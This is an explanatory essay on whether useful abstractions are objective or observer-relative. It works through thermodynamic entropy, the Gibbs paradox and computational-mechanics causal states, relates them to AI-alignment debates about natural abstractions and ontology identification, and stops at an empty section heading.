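# Whether useful abstractions are objective features of the world or depend on the observer

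## The question and its basic terms

An abstraction is a summary that discards detail and keeps what is needed for some prediction or action. A weather map is one, and so is the word "tree". Philosophers, physicists and computer scientists disagree about where good abstractions come from. Some hold that the world has its own structure, and that anyone who studies it carefully enough will arrive at the same summaries. Others hold that whether a summary is good depends on who uses it and for what purpose. The disagreement is old in physics, where it concerns quantities such as entropy. It now has practical importance in research on artificial intelligence (AI), because people who want to understand or direct an AI system need to know whether it sorts the world into the same categories they do.

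### A gas in a box

A litre of air holds roughly 2.5 × 10^22 molecules. In classical mechanics, a complete description of the air, called its microstate, gives three numbers for each molecule's position and three for its momentum, so n molecules take 6n numbers (Frigg and Werndl, *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023). Nobody has ever written down the microstate of a litre of air, but an engineer can predict well whether the container will burst by measuring pressure, volume and temperature.

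Many microstates share the same pressure, volume and temperature. If two molecules of the same kind swap positions and momenta, for example, none of these changes. A macrostate is a set of microstates that someone treats as the same, such as all those with a given pressure, volume and temperature. Every microstate belongs to exactly one macrostate, so the macrostates form a partition, or coarse-graining, of the space of microstates.

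With four molecules one can count everything. Suppose that two are red and two are blue, and that the only thing to know about a molecule is whether it is in the left or the right half of the box. There are then 2^4 = 16 microstates, and different records partition them differently:

| What the observer records | Number of macrostates | Microstates in each |
|---|---|---|
| How many molecules are on the left | 5 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 |
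| How many red molecules are on the left | 3 | 4, 8, 4 |
| How many red and how many blue are on the left | 9 | 1, 2, 1, 2, 4, 2, 1, 2, 1 |

The nine-way partition is finer than the other two, since anyone who has the separate counts can work out the total. Neither the five-way nor the three-way partition is finer than the other. Someone who knows that two molecules are on the left can't tell how many of them are red, and someone who knows only the number of red ones can't tell the total.

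The choice matters in physics because entropy depends on it. In Boltzmann's definition, the entropy of a macrostate is S = k log μ, where μ is the size of the set of microstates in it and k is a constant. Suppose both red molecules are on the left and both blue ones are on the right. For an observer who counts only the total on each side, this arrangement is one of six that look alike, so its entropy is k log 6. The same arrangement has entropy k log 4 for an observer who counts only red molecules, and k log 1, which is zero, for one who counts both colours.

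Shalizi and Moore note in *What Is a Macrostate?* that any set of measurements yields a partition, and then ask, "but why is one such partition better than another?" Physicists work with several. Thermodynamics describes a fluid by totals and averages for the whole fluid, while hydrodynamics uses densities that vary from place to place, and both have passed their tests. Sometimes the choice is only apparent. For an ideal gas with a fixed number of molecules, pressure and volume give the same partition as temperature and entropy.

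Bad partitions are also easy to define. One could sort the microstates of a litre of air by whether the number of molecules moving upwards is odd or even. This partition is well defined but useless as an abstraction, because collisions change the parity almost at once and nothing anyone cares about depends on it.

### What counts as an observer

Here, "observer" means anything that senses, predicts or acts, including a bacterium. John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), described how *E. coli* finds sugar in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview. The bacterium has a molecule on its surface that responds to sugar. If the sugar concentration has been rising, the bacterium keeps swimming. If it has been falling, the bacterium stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. This is enough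 to bring a whole tray of bacteria to a sugar cube. The bacterium's summary of its surroundings is little more than "rising" or "falling", which suits what it can detect, what it needs, what it can do and how much it can compute.

Each of those four can vary on its own, most obviously the sensors. The physicist Carlo Rovelli points out in *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?* (2015) that people see a three-dimensional space of colours because their eyes have three kinds of receptor, while light varies in a practically unlimited number of ways.

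The available operations also matter, even when the sensors stay the same. Rovelli's example is a box of air. If the only way to act on the air is a piston that changes the volume, one entropy function describes it. If the box instead has two pistons, one with a filter that lets oxygen through and the other with a filter that lets nitrogen through, a different entropy function describes the same air, because someone can now move the two gases independently.

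On the role of goals, Wentworth grants in the discussion under the 2021 post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that an alien who watched the Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of a tree, much as if it had never seen one.

The effect of an observer's goals depends on its computing power, which here includes memory. An observer that can store everything doesn't have to decide what matters, but one with little memory has to discard some information, and what it should discard depends on its goals. A reader in the same discussion compared this to file compression, where the best lossless method is the same whatever the user's aims, but the best lossy method depends on them.

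### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who call abstractions objective may mean any of the following:

- (a) Given an observer, there is a fact about which abstraction serves it best.
- (b) The best abstraction is the same for all observers.
- (c) Actual learners converge on the same abstractions.

Claims (a) and (b) differ in logical order. Everyone has a mother, but it does not follow that one woman is everyone's mother. Similarly, every observer may have a best abstraction even if no single abstraction is best for all observers. Claim (c) instead concerns which abstractions learners end up with, and learners can miss the best abstraction or share a bad one.

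The box with four molecules shows how (a) can hold without (b). Suppose one observer has to report how many molecules are on the left, and another has to report how many red molecules are there. The five-way partition is objectively best for the first task and the three-way partition for the second, because anything coarser would lose an answer the observer has to give, and anything finer would store a distinction that makes no difference to the task. The nine-way partition contains the information both observers need, but it would serve them equally well only if memory were unlimited, in which case nobody would need abstractions. An argument for (b) therefore has to show that different observers need the same information, not just that some sufficiently large record would contain what each of them needs.

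Shalizi and Moore prove a more serious version of (a). They show that once an observer's measurements are fixed, there is exactly one coarsest way to refine the resulting partition so that its macrostates predict their own future as well as possible. The result does not settle whether an observer with other instruments would arrive at the same partition.

Navigators from different cultures also use concepts suited to their own tools. A reader of Wentworth's post, drawing on 1995 work by Edwin Hutchins, described how traditional Polynesian navigators keep track of a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, which it could not have been because it was sometimes imaginary. The navigators had just as much trouble with the bird's-eye charts that Western sailors use.

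Claim (c) can hold without (b) when learners share their data or their design. Children who learn the night sky from the same star chart all come to see Orion because they share a chart and a vantage point. Orion's stars lie at very different distances, and an observer in another part of the galaxy would have no reason to group them. Neural networks may agree for similar reasons. Training a network to predict English captions for photographs strongly favours dividing up the pictures as English does, whether or not English divides them well. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) concedes that developers often set out to imitate human reasoning, and that the available hardware favours some designs over others. Both could make AI systems more alike even if quite different kinds of intelligence are possible.

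When pressed, Wentworth defends a position between (a) and (b). Someone on a tropical island who never meets snow will not have the concept, so observers do not all use the same abstractions. But in Wentworth's view they all choose from the same set, and their values and circumstances affect which abstractions they choose but not which are available. On this view the set is also discrete. A mind may have the concept of a tree or lack it, but there is no concept that is almost the concept of a tree. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critical review of Wentworth's programme, illustrates the idea with a spinning gear, whose speed and temperature are both natural things to track. One could also track any weighted sum of the two, and slightly changing the weights would give an endless series of slightly different summaries, but according to the hypothesis minds do not use those.

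Other readers of the 2021 post were not persuaded. One suggested distinguishing a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that short summaries often suffice, from a "unique abstraction hypothesis", that there is only one good set of them, and accepted only the first. Another asked why concepts should not change gradually with an observer's values, senses and training. Wentworth replied with the example of points on a page that form several clusters. Different algorithms will draw the edges a little differently, but they will find six clusters, or three, or two, and not a continuous range in between. This answer is convincing where things fall into distinct clusters, but less so for a concept like justice, which a third reader thought would depend heavily on human instincts and their evolutionary history.

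### What "objective" can mean

Part of the confusion comes from the word "objective", which has several senses. In one sense, something is objective if it is independent of minds, meaning it would be so even if nobody thought about it. People use the word this way when they speak of facts "out there" for scientists to discover.

Something may also be objective because it is the same from every perspective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives the example of a room that feels hot to one person and cold to another, though its temperature is the same for both. Thomas Nagel used the phrase "view from nowhere" for a description of the world that is free of any perspective, and Bernard Williams called it the "absolute conception".

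Some facts are relative but don't depend on anyone's opinion. The sky turns once a day only relative to the rotating Earth, but an unattended camera on a tripod will still record the circling stars. Rovelli thinks that entropy is relative in the same way. Hot tea cools regardless of what anyone knows about its molecules, but which macroscopic variables describe the tea depends on how other things interact with it. *The layers that build up the notion of time* (2021) makes the general point that a macroscopic description is always relative to a second physical system, which interacts with the first through only a few variables.

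The turning of the sky does not depend on minds, but it is not the same from every perspective. The value of a banknote is nearly the opposite, since everyone in a country agrees on it but it would vanish if they all stopped believing in it. An argument that entropy is not "in the head" therefore does not show that it is the same for every observer, as claim (b) requires. Much of the dispute over the Gibbs paradox, a puzzle about the entropy of mixing two gases, is about this difference between being independent of minds and being the same for every observer. If (a) is true and (b) is false, whether an abstraction is good is a matter of fact, but the answer can differ between observers.

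### The question in AI research

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that many kinds of learner in the same world come to use much the same abstractions. Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) presents it as three combined ideas: what matters about a physical system from far away fits into a short summary, everyday human concepts are such summaries, and a wide variety of minds will learn them. Later theorems about "natural latents" state conditions under which two learners must share a concept.

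In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth reasons that every collision between gas molecules multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their motion. Soon the observer can predict only from the quantities that collisions cannot change, which are the energy, the number of particles and the volume. This is as true for an alien or a superintelligence as for a person, which makes it a strong argument for (b) when the gas has only one kind of molecule. In air, the amounts of oxygen and nitrogen are also conserved, but whether an observer has any use for them separately depends on whether it has Rovelli's filters. For air, the argument therefore supports the common stock of quantities, from which observers may still choose differently.

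Huh and three colleagues at MIT proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. A representation is the list of numbers that a neural network uses to encode an input at a given layer. The hypothesis is that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. It combines an observation of type (c), that the networks' representations become more alike, with the explanation that all their data come from the same world.

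Critics dispute the Platonic explanation of why networks' representations align. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) distinguish a modest reading, on which networks approach a common model of the statistics behind their data, from a metaphysical one, on which they recover the structure of reality itself. They argue that similarity between networks does not establish the metaphysical reading, because it does not settle what the networks represent. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic account as unmotivated. Gröger and colleagues also dispute the observation itself in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), attributing part of the similarity to how researchers measure it.

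Ontology identification is the task of finding which parts of an AI system's internal model correspond to given human concepts. An agent's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to describe the world. Peter de Blanc raised an early form of the problem in 2011, when he asked what happens to an agent's goals if it replaces the model of the world in which they were stated. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center took up ontology identification in their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows. The problem arises because people care about trees, cars and other people, while an AI system may make predictions using quite different concepts.

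(b) is stronger than this task requires. It would be enough for a particular AI system and its users to share the relevant concepts, for whatever reason. But if the concepts match only because the AI learned from human writing, a later system that learns mainly from something else may not share them.

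## Are thermodynamic macrostates relative to an observer?

Thermodynamics began as a theory of engines, and its central quantity, entropy, limits how much work can be extracted from a system. If entropy rises by ΔS while the surroundings are at temperature T, the work that can be extracted falls by TΔS. According to the second law, the entropy of an isolated system never falls. Some leading physicists have thought that entropy depends partly on who is describing the system, even though these seem to be plain facts about gases and engines.

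### Maxwell and Jaynes

Work and heat both involve the motion of molecules. When a piston moves, its molecules move together, and the energy it passes on is work. When a gas warms up, its molecules move faster in every direction, and the energy that went in is heat. James Clerk Maxwell argued in 1878 that the difference depends on whether someone can make use of the motion. *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?* (Robertson and Prunkl, 2023) quotes him as writing that confusion is "not a property of material things in themselves" and exists only in relation to a mind. In his view, energy seems to go to waste only for a being who can get hold of some forms of energy but not others. Maxwell also imagined a more capable being, now known as Maxwell's demon, that watches single molecules and opens and closes a small door between two vessels of gas, so that fast molecules collect on one side and slow ones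 on the other. The entropy of the gas falls, and Maxwell thought that only human clumsiness stops people from doing the same.

The American physicist Edwin Jaynes went further in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965), denying that a physical object has an entropy at all. Someone studying a crystal of Rochelle salt might work with its temperature and pressure, and someone else with its temperature, strain and electric polarization. The two will measure different entropy functions on the same crystal, so it is meaningless to ask for "the" entropy until someone has named the variables. Jaynes called entropy "anthropomorphic" for this reason. The number of microstates that fit the chosen variables, W in the formula S = k log W, can be read as a measure of how ignorant the experimenter is of the true microstate or of how much control the experimenter has over it. Much of the later dispute is about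 which reading is right.

The microstate of a gas fixes its total energy, but its entropy also depends on what an experimenter chooses to measure, as in the box of four coloured molecules. Two experimenters can therefore disagree about the entropy of the same gas without either making a mistake.

### The Gibbs paradox

The standard test case is the mixing of two gases. A box has a partition in the middle, with one mole of gas A on the left and one mole of gas B on the right, both at 300 K and the same pressure. Someone takes out the partition and the gases mix. Each molecule now has twice as much room, so the number of microstates doubles once for every molecule, and there are 2N of them, where N is about 6 × 10^23. Boltzmann's formula gives

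ΔS = k ln 2^(2N) = 2Nk ln 2 = 2R ln 2 ≈ 11.5 J/K,

where R = Nk ≈ 8.31 J/K. At 300 K the lost work is TΔS ≈ 3.5 kJ, enough to lift a 70-kilogram person about five metres.

If both sides hold the same gas, the molecules still mix, but putting the partition back restores the original state, so the entropy can't have changed. The lecture notes *Gibbs paradox* show that a simple count of microstates still gives an increase of 2R ln 2. Oddly, the size of the increase also doesn't depend on how much the gases differ. Helium and argon give 11.5 J/K, and so would two gases that differed in a single barely detectable property, but identical gases give zero.

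Textbooks usually credit quantum theory with solving the Gibbs paradox, because in quantum theory exchanging two identical particles does not produce a new state. Jaynes accepted this in 1965 but later changed his mind after reading Josiah Willard Gibbs's work from the 1870s. In *The Gibbs Paradox*, Jaynes (1992) argues that there was never a paradox, only two meanings of "restore". Restoring the original state means returning every A molecule to the left and every B molecule to the right if the gases are different, but only returning the original amount of gas to each side if they are identical.

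Jaynes illustrated this with a story about argon. Suppose argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which are identical except that A2 dissolves in "Whifnium", an undiscovered element. Bob, a chemist of today, unknowingly mixes a mole of each and assigns the mixing zero entropy. Alice, a chemist of the next century, has a piston made of Whifnium. (The names Alice and Bob come from Robertson and Prunkl's version of the paradox.) She replaces the partition between the gases with her piston. A2 seeps through until its pressure is the same on both sides, but A1 can't, so it pushes the piston to the far end of the box, doing RT ln 2 ≈ 1.7 kJ of work. A second piston, made of an element that lets only A1 through, extracts the same amount of work from A2. The total is 3.5 kJ, which equals TΔS. The energy comes from the surroundings as heat, and the argon stays at 300 K throughout.

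Both chemists are right about the work they can extract. From his figure of zero, Bob correctly predicts that he can't get any work out of the mixing with his equipment. From her figure of 11.5 J/K, Alice correctly predicts how much work her pistons will deliver, and if she mixes the gases without them, she can calculate how much work she has lost. Their figures would differ even if every atom followed the same path in both experiments.

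Alice can also trick Bob by hiding the pistons. Bob will then see 3.5 kJ of heat leave the surroundings and turn entirely into work, while the argon appears to end up just as it started. To him, this looks like a clear violation of the second law. Alice calculates that the surroundings lost 11.5 J/K of entropy and the argon gained the same amount. If A2 is itself a mixture of two kinds, someone better equipped could fool Alice in the same way. Jaynes therefore restated the second law as the claim that nobody can reproducibly lower the entropy by manipulating only the variables that define it. In Jaynes's view, the discovery of isotopes was close to a real example of Alice and Bob's scenario, and it left several textbooks confused about whether to count the entropy of mixing isotopes.

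### Observational entropy

Quantum theory has the same problem in another form. Its standard measure of uncertainty about a state, the von Neumann entropy, never changes in an isolated system. But a mole of gas that expands into an empty space as large as its own gains R ln 2 of thermodynamic entropy. John von Neumann's explanation in 1932 was that entropy changes over time because the observer cannot measure everything that is measurable in principle. The modern version of this idea is observational entropy. In the notation of Bai, Buscemi and colleagues (2025), in *Macroscopic states and operations*, it is

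S = −Σ p(i) log [p(i) / V(i)].

Here p(i) is the probability of measurement outcome i, and V(i) is the outcome's volume, which for a simple classical system is the number of microstates that would give that outcome. The formula is the sum of Σ p(i) log V(i), which is the average Boltzmann entropy of the macrostates without the constant k, and −Σ p(i) log p(i), which is the uncertainty about which macrostate the system is in.

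The box with two red and two blue molecules again starts with both red molecules on the left and both blue ones on the right. For an observer who counts each colour on each side, the entropy is log 1 = 0. Later, each side has one molecule of each colour. Someone who had followed every molecule would still know the microstate exactly, but four microstates fit the new counts, so the observational entropy has risen to log 4. A second observer, who records only the total on the left, sees two molecules both times, so the entropy stays at log 6. As with Alice and Bob, the entropy rises for one observer and not for the other.

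Observational entropy is therefore relative to a measurement. In its general form, it also depends on a prior, the probabilities assigned to microstates before the measurement. The formula above assumes these are equal. Brigham (2026), in *How reversibility becomes irreversible*, reports that Teruaki Nagasawa and colleagues recently treated a measurement and a prior together as an "inferential reference frame". A state is macroscopic in a given frame if the observer can infer it perfectly from the measurement results. Bai and colleagues show that if the prior probabilities are equal, the observational entropy of an isolated system that starts in such a state never falls below its initial value. This gives a second law for each measurement, but no rule for choosing the measurement. The prior also raises a difficulty absent from the case of Alice and Bob. Anyone can inspect a piston, but two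 people with the same instruments might choose different priors, and the result is only as objective as their reasons for that choice.

### Ice, milk and ignorance

The philosopher David Albert asks why our ignorance should make milk dissolve in coffee. Shalizi and Moore similarly write that if entropy is a lack of knowledge, an ice cube melts when someone becomes sufficiently ignorant of it, "which is absurd". Rising entropy drives many physical processes, and whether they happen doesn't depend on who is watching.

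The objection refutes the view that ignorance makes things happen. The physicist Seth Lloyd came close to inviting it when he wrote that entropy is the information we don't have and is "therefore subjective". But Jaynes's argument doesn't require ignorance to make anything happen. Argon mixes the same way whether or not anyone has heard of Whifnium, and Alice and Bob differ only about how much work they could have got from the mixing. They would agree about the ice cube, because each can tell ice from water.

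In *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019), Goldstein, Lebowitz and two colleagues try to define entropy without reference to an observer's beliefs. Gibbs's formula for entropy applies to a probability distribution, whereas Boltzmann's applies to an individual system in a particular microstate. They note that the two formulas give nearly the same value for a large system in equilibrium but can disagree out of equilibrium, and they argue that when the two disagree, Boltzmann's corresponds to thermodynamic entropy. If so, a cup of coffee has an entropy even if nobody has any beliefs about it. But Boltzmann's formula still requires a division of the microstates into macrostates, so entropy can differ between observers who divide them differently, even though it doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

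Neumaier argues in *Entropy and knowledge* that concepts such as entropy make sense only within an adequate model of a system, and that any two adequate models agree on the entropy. The implications depend on what a model must be adequate for. If it must cover everything anyone could ever do to the argon, Bob's model is inadequate, but Alice's may be too, and no chemist can be sure of having an adequate one. If it must cover only a stated set of operations, Bob's model is adequate for his equipment, and Neumaier's principle is compatible with what Jaynes says.

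### Shalizi's backwards arrow of time

In 2004 Cosma Shalizi published a more technical objection, *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic*. It argues against the view, which Shalizi attributes to Jaynes and his school, that a system's entropy is an ideal observer's uncertainty about its microstate. Shalizi adds the assumptions that the laws of motion are invertible, so that different microstates never evolve into the same one, and that the observer revises probabilities by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for taking account of new evidence. It follows that entropy tends to fall.

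The four-molecule box again shows why. Suppose the observer has no idea which of the 16 microstates the box is in, so the uncertainty is log2 16 = 4 bits. As the molecules move, invertible motion only reshuffles the 16 possibilities, and the uncertainty stays at 4 bits. The observer then counts the molecules on the left. A count of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 leaves 1, 4, 6, 4 or 1 possibilities respectively, so the average uncertainty falls to about 1.97 bits. Further motion leaves the uncertainty unchanged, and further counts can only lower the average. Real entropy does not behave like this, so at least one of the assumptions is false.

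Jaynes's derivation of the second law avoids the conclusion that entropy falls by not using Bayes's rule. At each moment Jaynes picks the most uncertain distribution that fits the current measurements and ignores the earlier ones. Shalizi finds no statistical justification for ignoring them. Yet Jaynes did use the past to explain spin echoes, in which nuclear spins seem to settle into disorder but later return to order because of what the experimenter did to them beforehand. If the observer keeps all the data and still picks the most uncertain distribution that fits, entropy falls anyway, because each measurement narrows the choice. Shalizi also rejects the defence that real observers lack the computing power to trace the past forward, since an observer with a faster computer could then lower the entropy of something merely by watching it. Shalizi thinks the least troublesome option is to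 stop equating entropy with uncertainty and define it by the volume of microstates compatible with the current macroscopic state.

Defenders of the informational view can answer that the second law applies to closed systems, and a system that someone keeps measuring is not closed, as the blog post *Bayesian thermodynamics, measurements and the arrow of time* (2013) points out. Wallace (2023), in *Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility*, explains in general terms where the missing entropy goes. A device that gathers information must end up in a state that records the result, and the entropy moves into the record. In the four-molecule box, the observer's uncertainty falls by 2.03 bits on average, and the record, which can read anything from 0 to 4, has exactly that much entropy. To use the device again, the observer has to clear the record, which moves its entropy somewhere else.

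The answer explains why nobody gains anything from the fall in entropy, but not why entropy rises. When one mole of a gas mixes with one mole of a different gas, thermodynamic entropy rises by 11.5 J/K. The ideal observer's uncertainty does not change between measurements, and the observer's records are far too small to make up the difference, since a million bits amount to only about 10^-17 J/K. Shalizi is therefore right that entropy is not an ideal observer's total uncertainty.

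However, Jaynes had said something very similar in a 1965 paper. He calculated the entropy after an experiment from all the microstates that fit the new readings, including those that could not have developed from the starting conditions. This entropy depends on the variables in use, not on everything the experimenter knows. The same is true of observational entropy and of the definition Shalizi prefers. Shalizi's argument rules out defining entropy as ignorance, but not defining it relative to a choice of variables.

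### Relative to resources

Several philosophers have accepted that entropy is relative and tried to say what it is relative to. Wayne Myrvold calls Maxwell's view "means-relative". On this view, heat, work and entropy depend on the means an agent, human or not, has for manipulating a system. Myrvold thinks it is misleading to call them subjective, because these means are physical.

An example of Wallace's supports Myrvold's emphasis on means over knowledge. Suppose all the gas in a box is in the left half. Someone who can quickly slide in a partition can trap the gas there and then let it expand slowly against the partition, gaining about 1.7 kJ of work per mole at 300 K. Someone who knows equally well where the gas is, but can only heat the box or slowly change its size, gains nothing from that knowledge. Information lowers entropy only if it concerns something the agent can control. By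 the same reasoning, reading about Whifnium would not let Bob get any work out of his argon. This settles the question that Jaynes's two readings of W left open, in favour of control.

Robertson and Prunkl group Myrvold's view with resource theory and control theory, because all three concern what an agent can achieve with a fixed set of operations. They conclude that thermodynamics is relative to resources but objective. They reject Maxwell's stronger claim that the line between heat and work depends on a human point of view. In quantum mechanics, they point out, one can split the change in a system's energy into a part due to its interaction with its environment, which corresponds to heat, and a part due to changes in its own energy function, which corresponds to work. Neither part involves any notion of order. They also note that experimenters can now manipulate single molecules, as Maxwell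 hoped, but that this has not changed the maximum efficiency of an engine.

Robert Nozick sets a harder test, on which a feature is more objective the less it varies from one perspective to another. A flower's look fails this test because the flower looks different to a bumblebee. The entropy of mixing seems to fail too, since it is 11.5 J/K for Alice and zero for Bob. Robertson and Prunkl reply by comparing entropy to time in special relativity. Observers in relative motion measure different times between the same two events, but they all agree on how much time passes in any given frame of reference. Similarly, Bob can agree that the entropy rises by 11.5 J/K relative to Alice's pistons. Relativity also has a quantity, the spacetime interval, that is the same in every frame. They think this makes the interval more fundamental than the times, but no more objective.

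The reply works, but not by itself, because naming the perspective makes almost anything invariant. Everyone can agree, for example, that coriander tastes of soap to Ann. Entropy differs from taste because its perspective consists of equipment, which anyone can examine and a machine could operate. The comparison with relativity is also imperfect, because some perspectives in thermodynamics contain more information than others. In relativity, each observer can work out the other's times. In thermodynamics, Robertson and Prunkl cite a result by Philippe Faist and Renato Renner showing how to recover Bob's description from Alice's, but Bob cannot in general work out Alice's from his own.

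The remaining disagreement is partly verbal. *Thermostatistics, information, subjectivity, why is this association so disturbing?* (Lairez, 2023) defends "subjective" entropy, but uses the word to mean only that the observer plays a role. Two scientists with the same information would still reach the same conclusion, so Robertson and Prunkl would call entropy in this sense objective.

### Macrostates as correlations

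Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker reach a similar position by a different argument in *The Road to Maxwell's Demon* (2012). They treat the observer as another physical system. When a thermometer sits in a gas, each level of the mercury corresponds to a set of the gas's microstates. These sets are the gas's macrostates relative to the thermometer. A pressure gauge would divide the microstates differently. The macrostates are relative to an observer but objective, because they result from a physical interaction.

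In *How macrostates come about?*, Gömöri, Gyenis and Hofer-Szabó turn this into an exact definition. They list every pair of an observer state and a system state that can occur together, and link any two pairs that share an observer state or a system state. The linked pairs form separate clusters, each of which defines one macrostate. A perfect counter attached to the four-molecule box gives five clusters, one for each possible number of molecules on the left. If the counter sometimes shows 2 when there are 3, the clusters for 2 and 3 merge, and with enough errors of this kind only one macrostate is left. Because every real instrument is a little noisy, they also discuss weaker definitions that rely on statistical inference. They show that two observers measuring the same system together may produce one common partition, two different ones or none.

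This definition leaves open whether the macrostates are useful. Hemmo and Shenker distinguish the sets of microstates that a creature can tell apart from the sets that obey thermodynamic laws, such as the ideal gas law. For humans, the two kinds of set have "a useful degree of overlap", which Hemmo and Shenker regard as a contingent fact about how humans are built. A creature with different senses might group the microstates of a gas into sets that obey no simple law.

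This seems right about the senses, but it leaves out what people do with them. A metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature, and people adopted thermometers because their readings fit into laws that sensations of touch do not. Jaynes says that experimenters may choose any variables they like, but that only a set of variables with reproducible relations among them, such as an equation of state, has an entropy that obeys a second law. Some of the overlap is therefore luck, and some results from a search that the theory of causal states describes exactly.

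### Wallace's two versions of the second law

David Wallace separates what depends on the observer from what doesn't by distinguishing two versions of the second law. One is that entropy does not decrease, and the other consists of two older statements by Kelvin and Clausius. As Wallace informally puts it, no process that can be repeated indefinitely will extract energy from a single heat bath (a very large body at a uniform temperature), and none will move heat from a colder bath to a hotter one without using energy overall.

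The principle that entropy doesn't decrease is relative to a coarse-graining, and anyone with finer control can break it. Wallace calls such an agent a demon of the first kind. If two boxes hold different isotopes of chlorine, someone who can tell the isotopes apart is such a demon relative to someone who can't. Maxwell's original demon is also of this kind, for as long as its memory has room for new measurements. But these demons soon have nothing more to gain, because the isotopes mix or the memory fills up. A demon of the second kind would break Kelvin's or Clausius's statement of the second law, and could power the electricity grid with heat from the air. Wallace argues that the laws of physics rule this out for everyone. The laws are reversible, so they never map a set of possible microstates into a smaller one, and extracting the energy of a heat bath would mean turning its many possible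 high-energy states into a few low-energy ones.

The result holds even for an agent who can control every molecule. For that agent entropy never changes, so, as Maxwell thought, it would see no energy dissipated. But he was wrong to think that only our inability to control individual molecules prevents violations of the second law.

Wallace's absolute version still depends on what the agent knows at the start. In this framework, a heat bath is a body about which the agent knows only that it has reached equilibrium. An agent that was told a body's exact quantum state, and had full control over the body, could extract all of its energy. Measuring the state instead would not help, because the measurement process would cancel the gain.

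### Consequences for claims (a) and (b)

Jaynes, Myrvold, Lairez, and Robertson and Prunkl all give an answer that is relative to the observer but rests on a fact anyone can check by measuring work. This fits claim (a), that for a given observer there is a fact about which abstraction is best, but doesn't quite establish it. The Gibbs paradox shows that once the variables are fixed, so is the entropy. It doesn't show that an observer has one best set of variables, and Jaynes leaves that choice open. Alice can ignore her pistons and use Bob's variables, and all her predictions about ordinary experiments will still be correct. To establish (a), one has to say what the variables are for, such as extracting the most work or making the best predictions.

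Hemmo and Shenker offer less support for (a). On their account, which macrostates an instrument produces is a matter of fact, but whether those macrostates are good abstractions depends on how far they overlap with the laws.

All of these positions count against (b), the claim that the best abstraction is the same for all observers. A partition that separates A1 from A2 lets Alice extract 3.5 kJ of work, but it is useless to Bob, who can neither measure nor use the difference. Goldstein and colleagues show that entropy needn't involve anyone's beliefs, but this would support (b) only if one partition were privileged. The obvious candidate is the finest partition, which records the exact microstate, but it summarizes nothing, and under it entropy never changes, so there is no second law to use.

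Wallace comes closest to (b), because the Kelvin and Clausius statements apply equally to Alice, Bob and Maxwell's demon. But these statements limit what anyone can do; they don't determine which macrostates an observer should use. Thermodynamics fits better with Wentworth's weaker view, that observers choose from a common set of abstractions. Like the oxygen and nitrogen in air, A1 and A2 would belong to that set even before anyone discovered Whifnium.

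## How observation and dynamics together fix a macrostate

Jaynes left the choice of variables to the experimenter. Cosma Shalizi and Cristopher Moore made prediction the purpose of that choice, in a paper they circulated in 2003 and published in *Foundations of Physics* two decades later. They argue that macrostates are both objective consequences of a system's dynamics and reflections of our ignorance, because the observer chooses what to measure and the laws of motion then determine which macrostates best predict those measurements.

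### From observations to causal states

The observer first picks some quantities and measures them at regular intervals, which partitions the microstates. The observer then puts past records in the same class if they give the same probabilities for all future readings, however different the records look. Each class is a causal state.

The observer then compares the causal states with the original macrostates. If the current reading isn't enough to identify the causal state, the observer must add another variable or keep a record of earlier readings. If two readings always lead to the same predictions, the observer can merge them. The process stops when the macrostates have the Markov property, which means that the observer can predict future macrostates from the current one as well as from the whole past. For a particle moving at constant velocity, position and velocity together have this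 property, but position alone does not, because one needs two successive positions to know where the particle is going.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, use "causal" only in an extremely weak sense, in which one kind of event regularly follows another. A falling barometer can help identify the causal state of the weather, but pushing the needle down won't cause a storm. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, therefore warn that causal states support conclusions about interventions only if the system is fully observed.

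Two quantities describe how much a process remembers:

- Statistical complexity is the average number of bits needed to record which causal state the process is in. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) describes it as the least information from which one could reproduce the process.
- Predictive information is the number of bits by which knowing the past reduces uncertainty about the future.

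Predictive information and statistical complexity are both zero for a series of fair coin tosses, because every past gives the same forecast and so there is only one causal state. For a signal that repeats every eight steps, both are log2 8 = 3 bits. Predictive information is never greater than statistical complexity, and it is often smaller, because an observer may have to remember a whole bit that changes the forecast only slightly.

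Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no other way of classifying pasts predicts better than the causal states, and that no equally good one has a lower statistical complexity. To illustrate the main step of the proof, suppose a forecaster lumps together pasts after which the chance of rain is 10% and equally common pasts after which it is 90%. The forecast for the combined class is 50%, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty instead of 0.47. A classification that predicts as well as the causal states can therefore subdivide them but not mix them, and subdividing adds to what the observer has to store. Any classification that matches the causal states in both prediction and simplicity must group pasts the same way, except perhaps for pasts that have zero probability.

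This supports claim (a) in a way that thermodynamics alone could not. An observer who wants to predict a given set of measurements has exactly one best set of macrostates. But the result holds only for the observables the observer started with, and a different instrument will generally lead to different causal states. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026) similarly accepts a macroscopic description only if it keeps exactly the microscopic distinctions needed to determine a future observable, which someone has to specify first.

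The uniqueness result also assumes that the observer wants to predict futures of every length. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that two pasts may lead to the same predictions for the near future and different ones only later. Someone who cares only about tomorrow's weather could merge two pasts that lead to different forecasts only for next week, and would have a simpler set of states that predicts tomorrow just as well. The best set of states can therefore depend on the observer's goals even after the instruments are chosen.

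### Adding and merging variables

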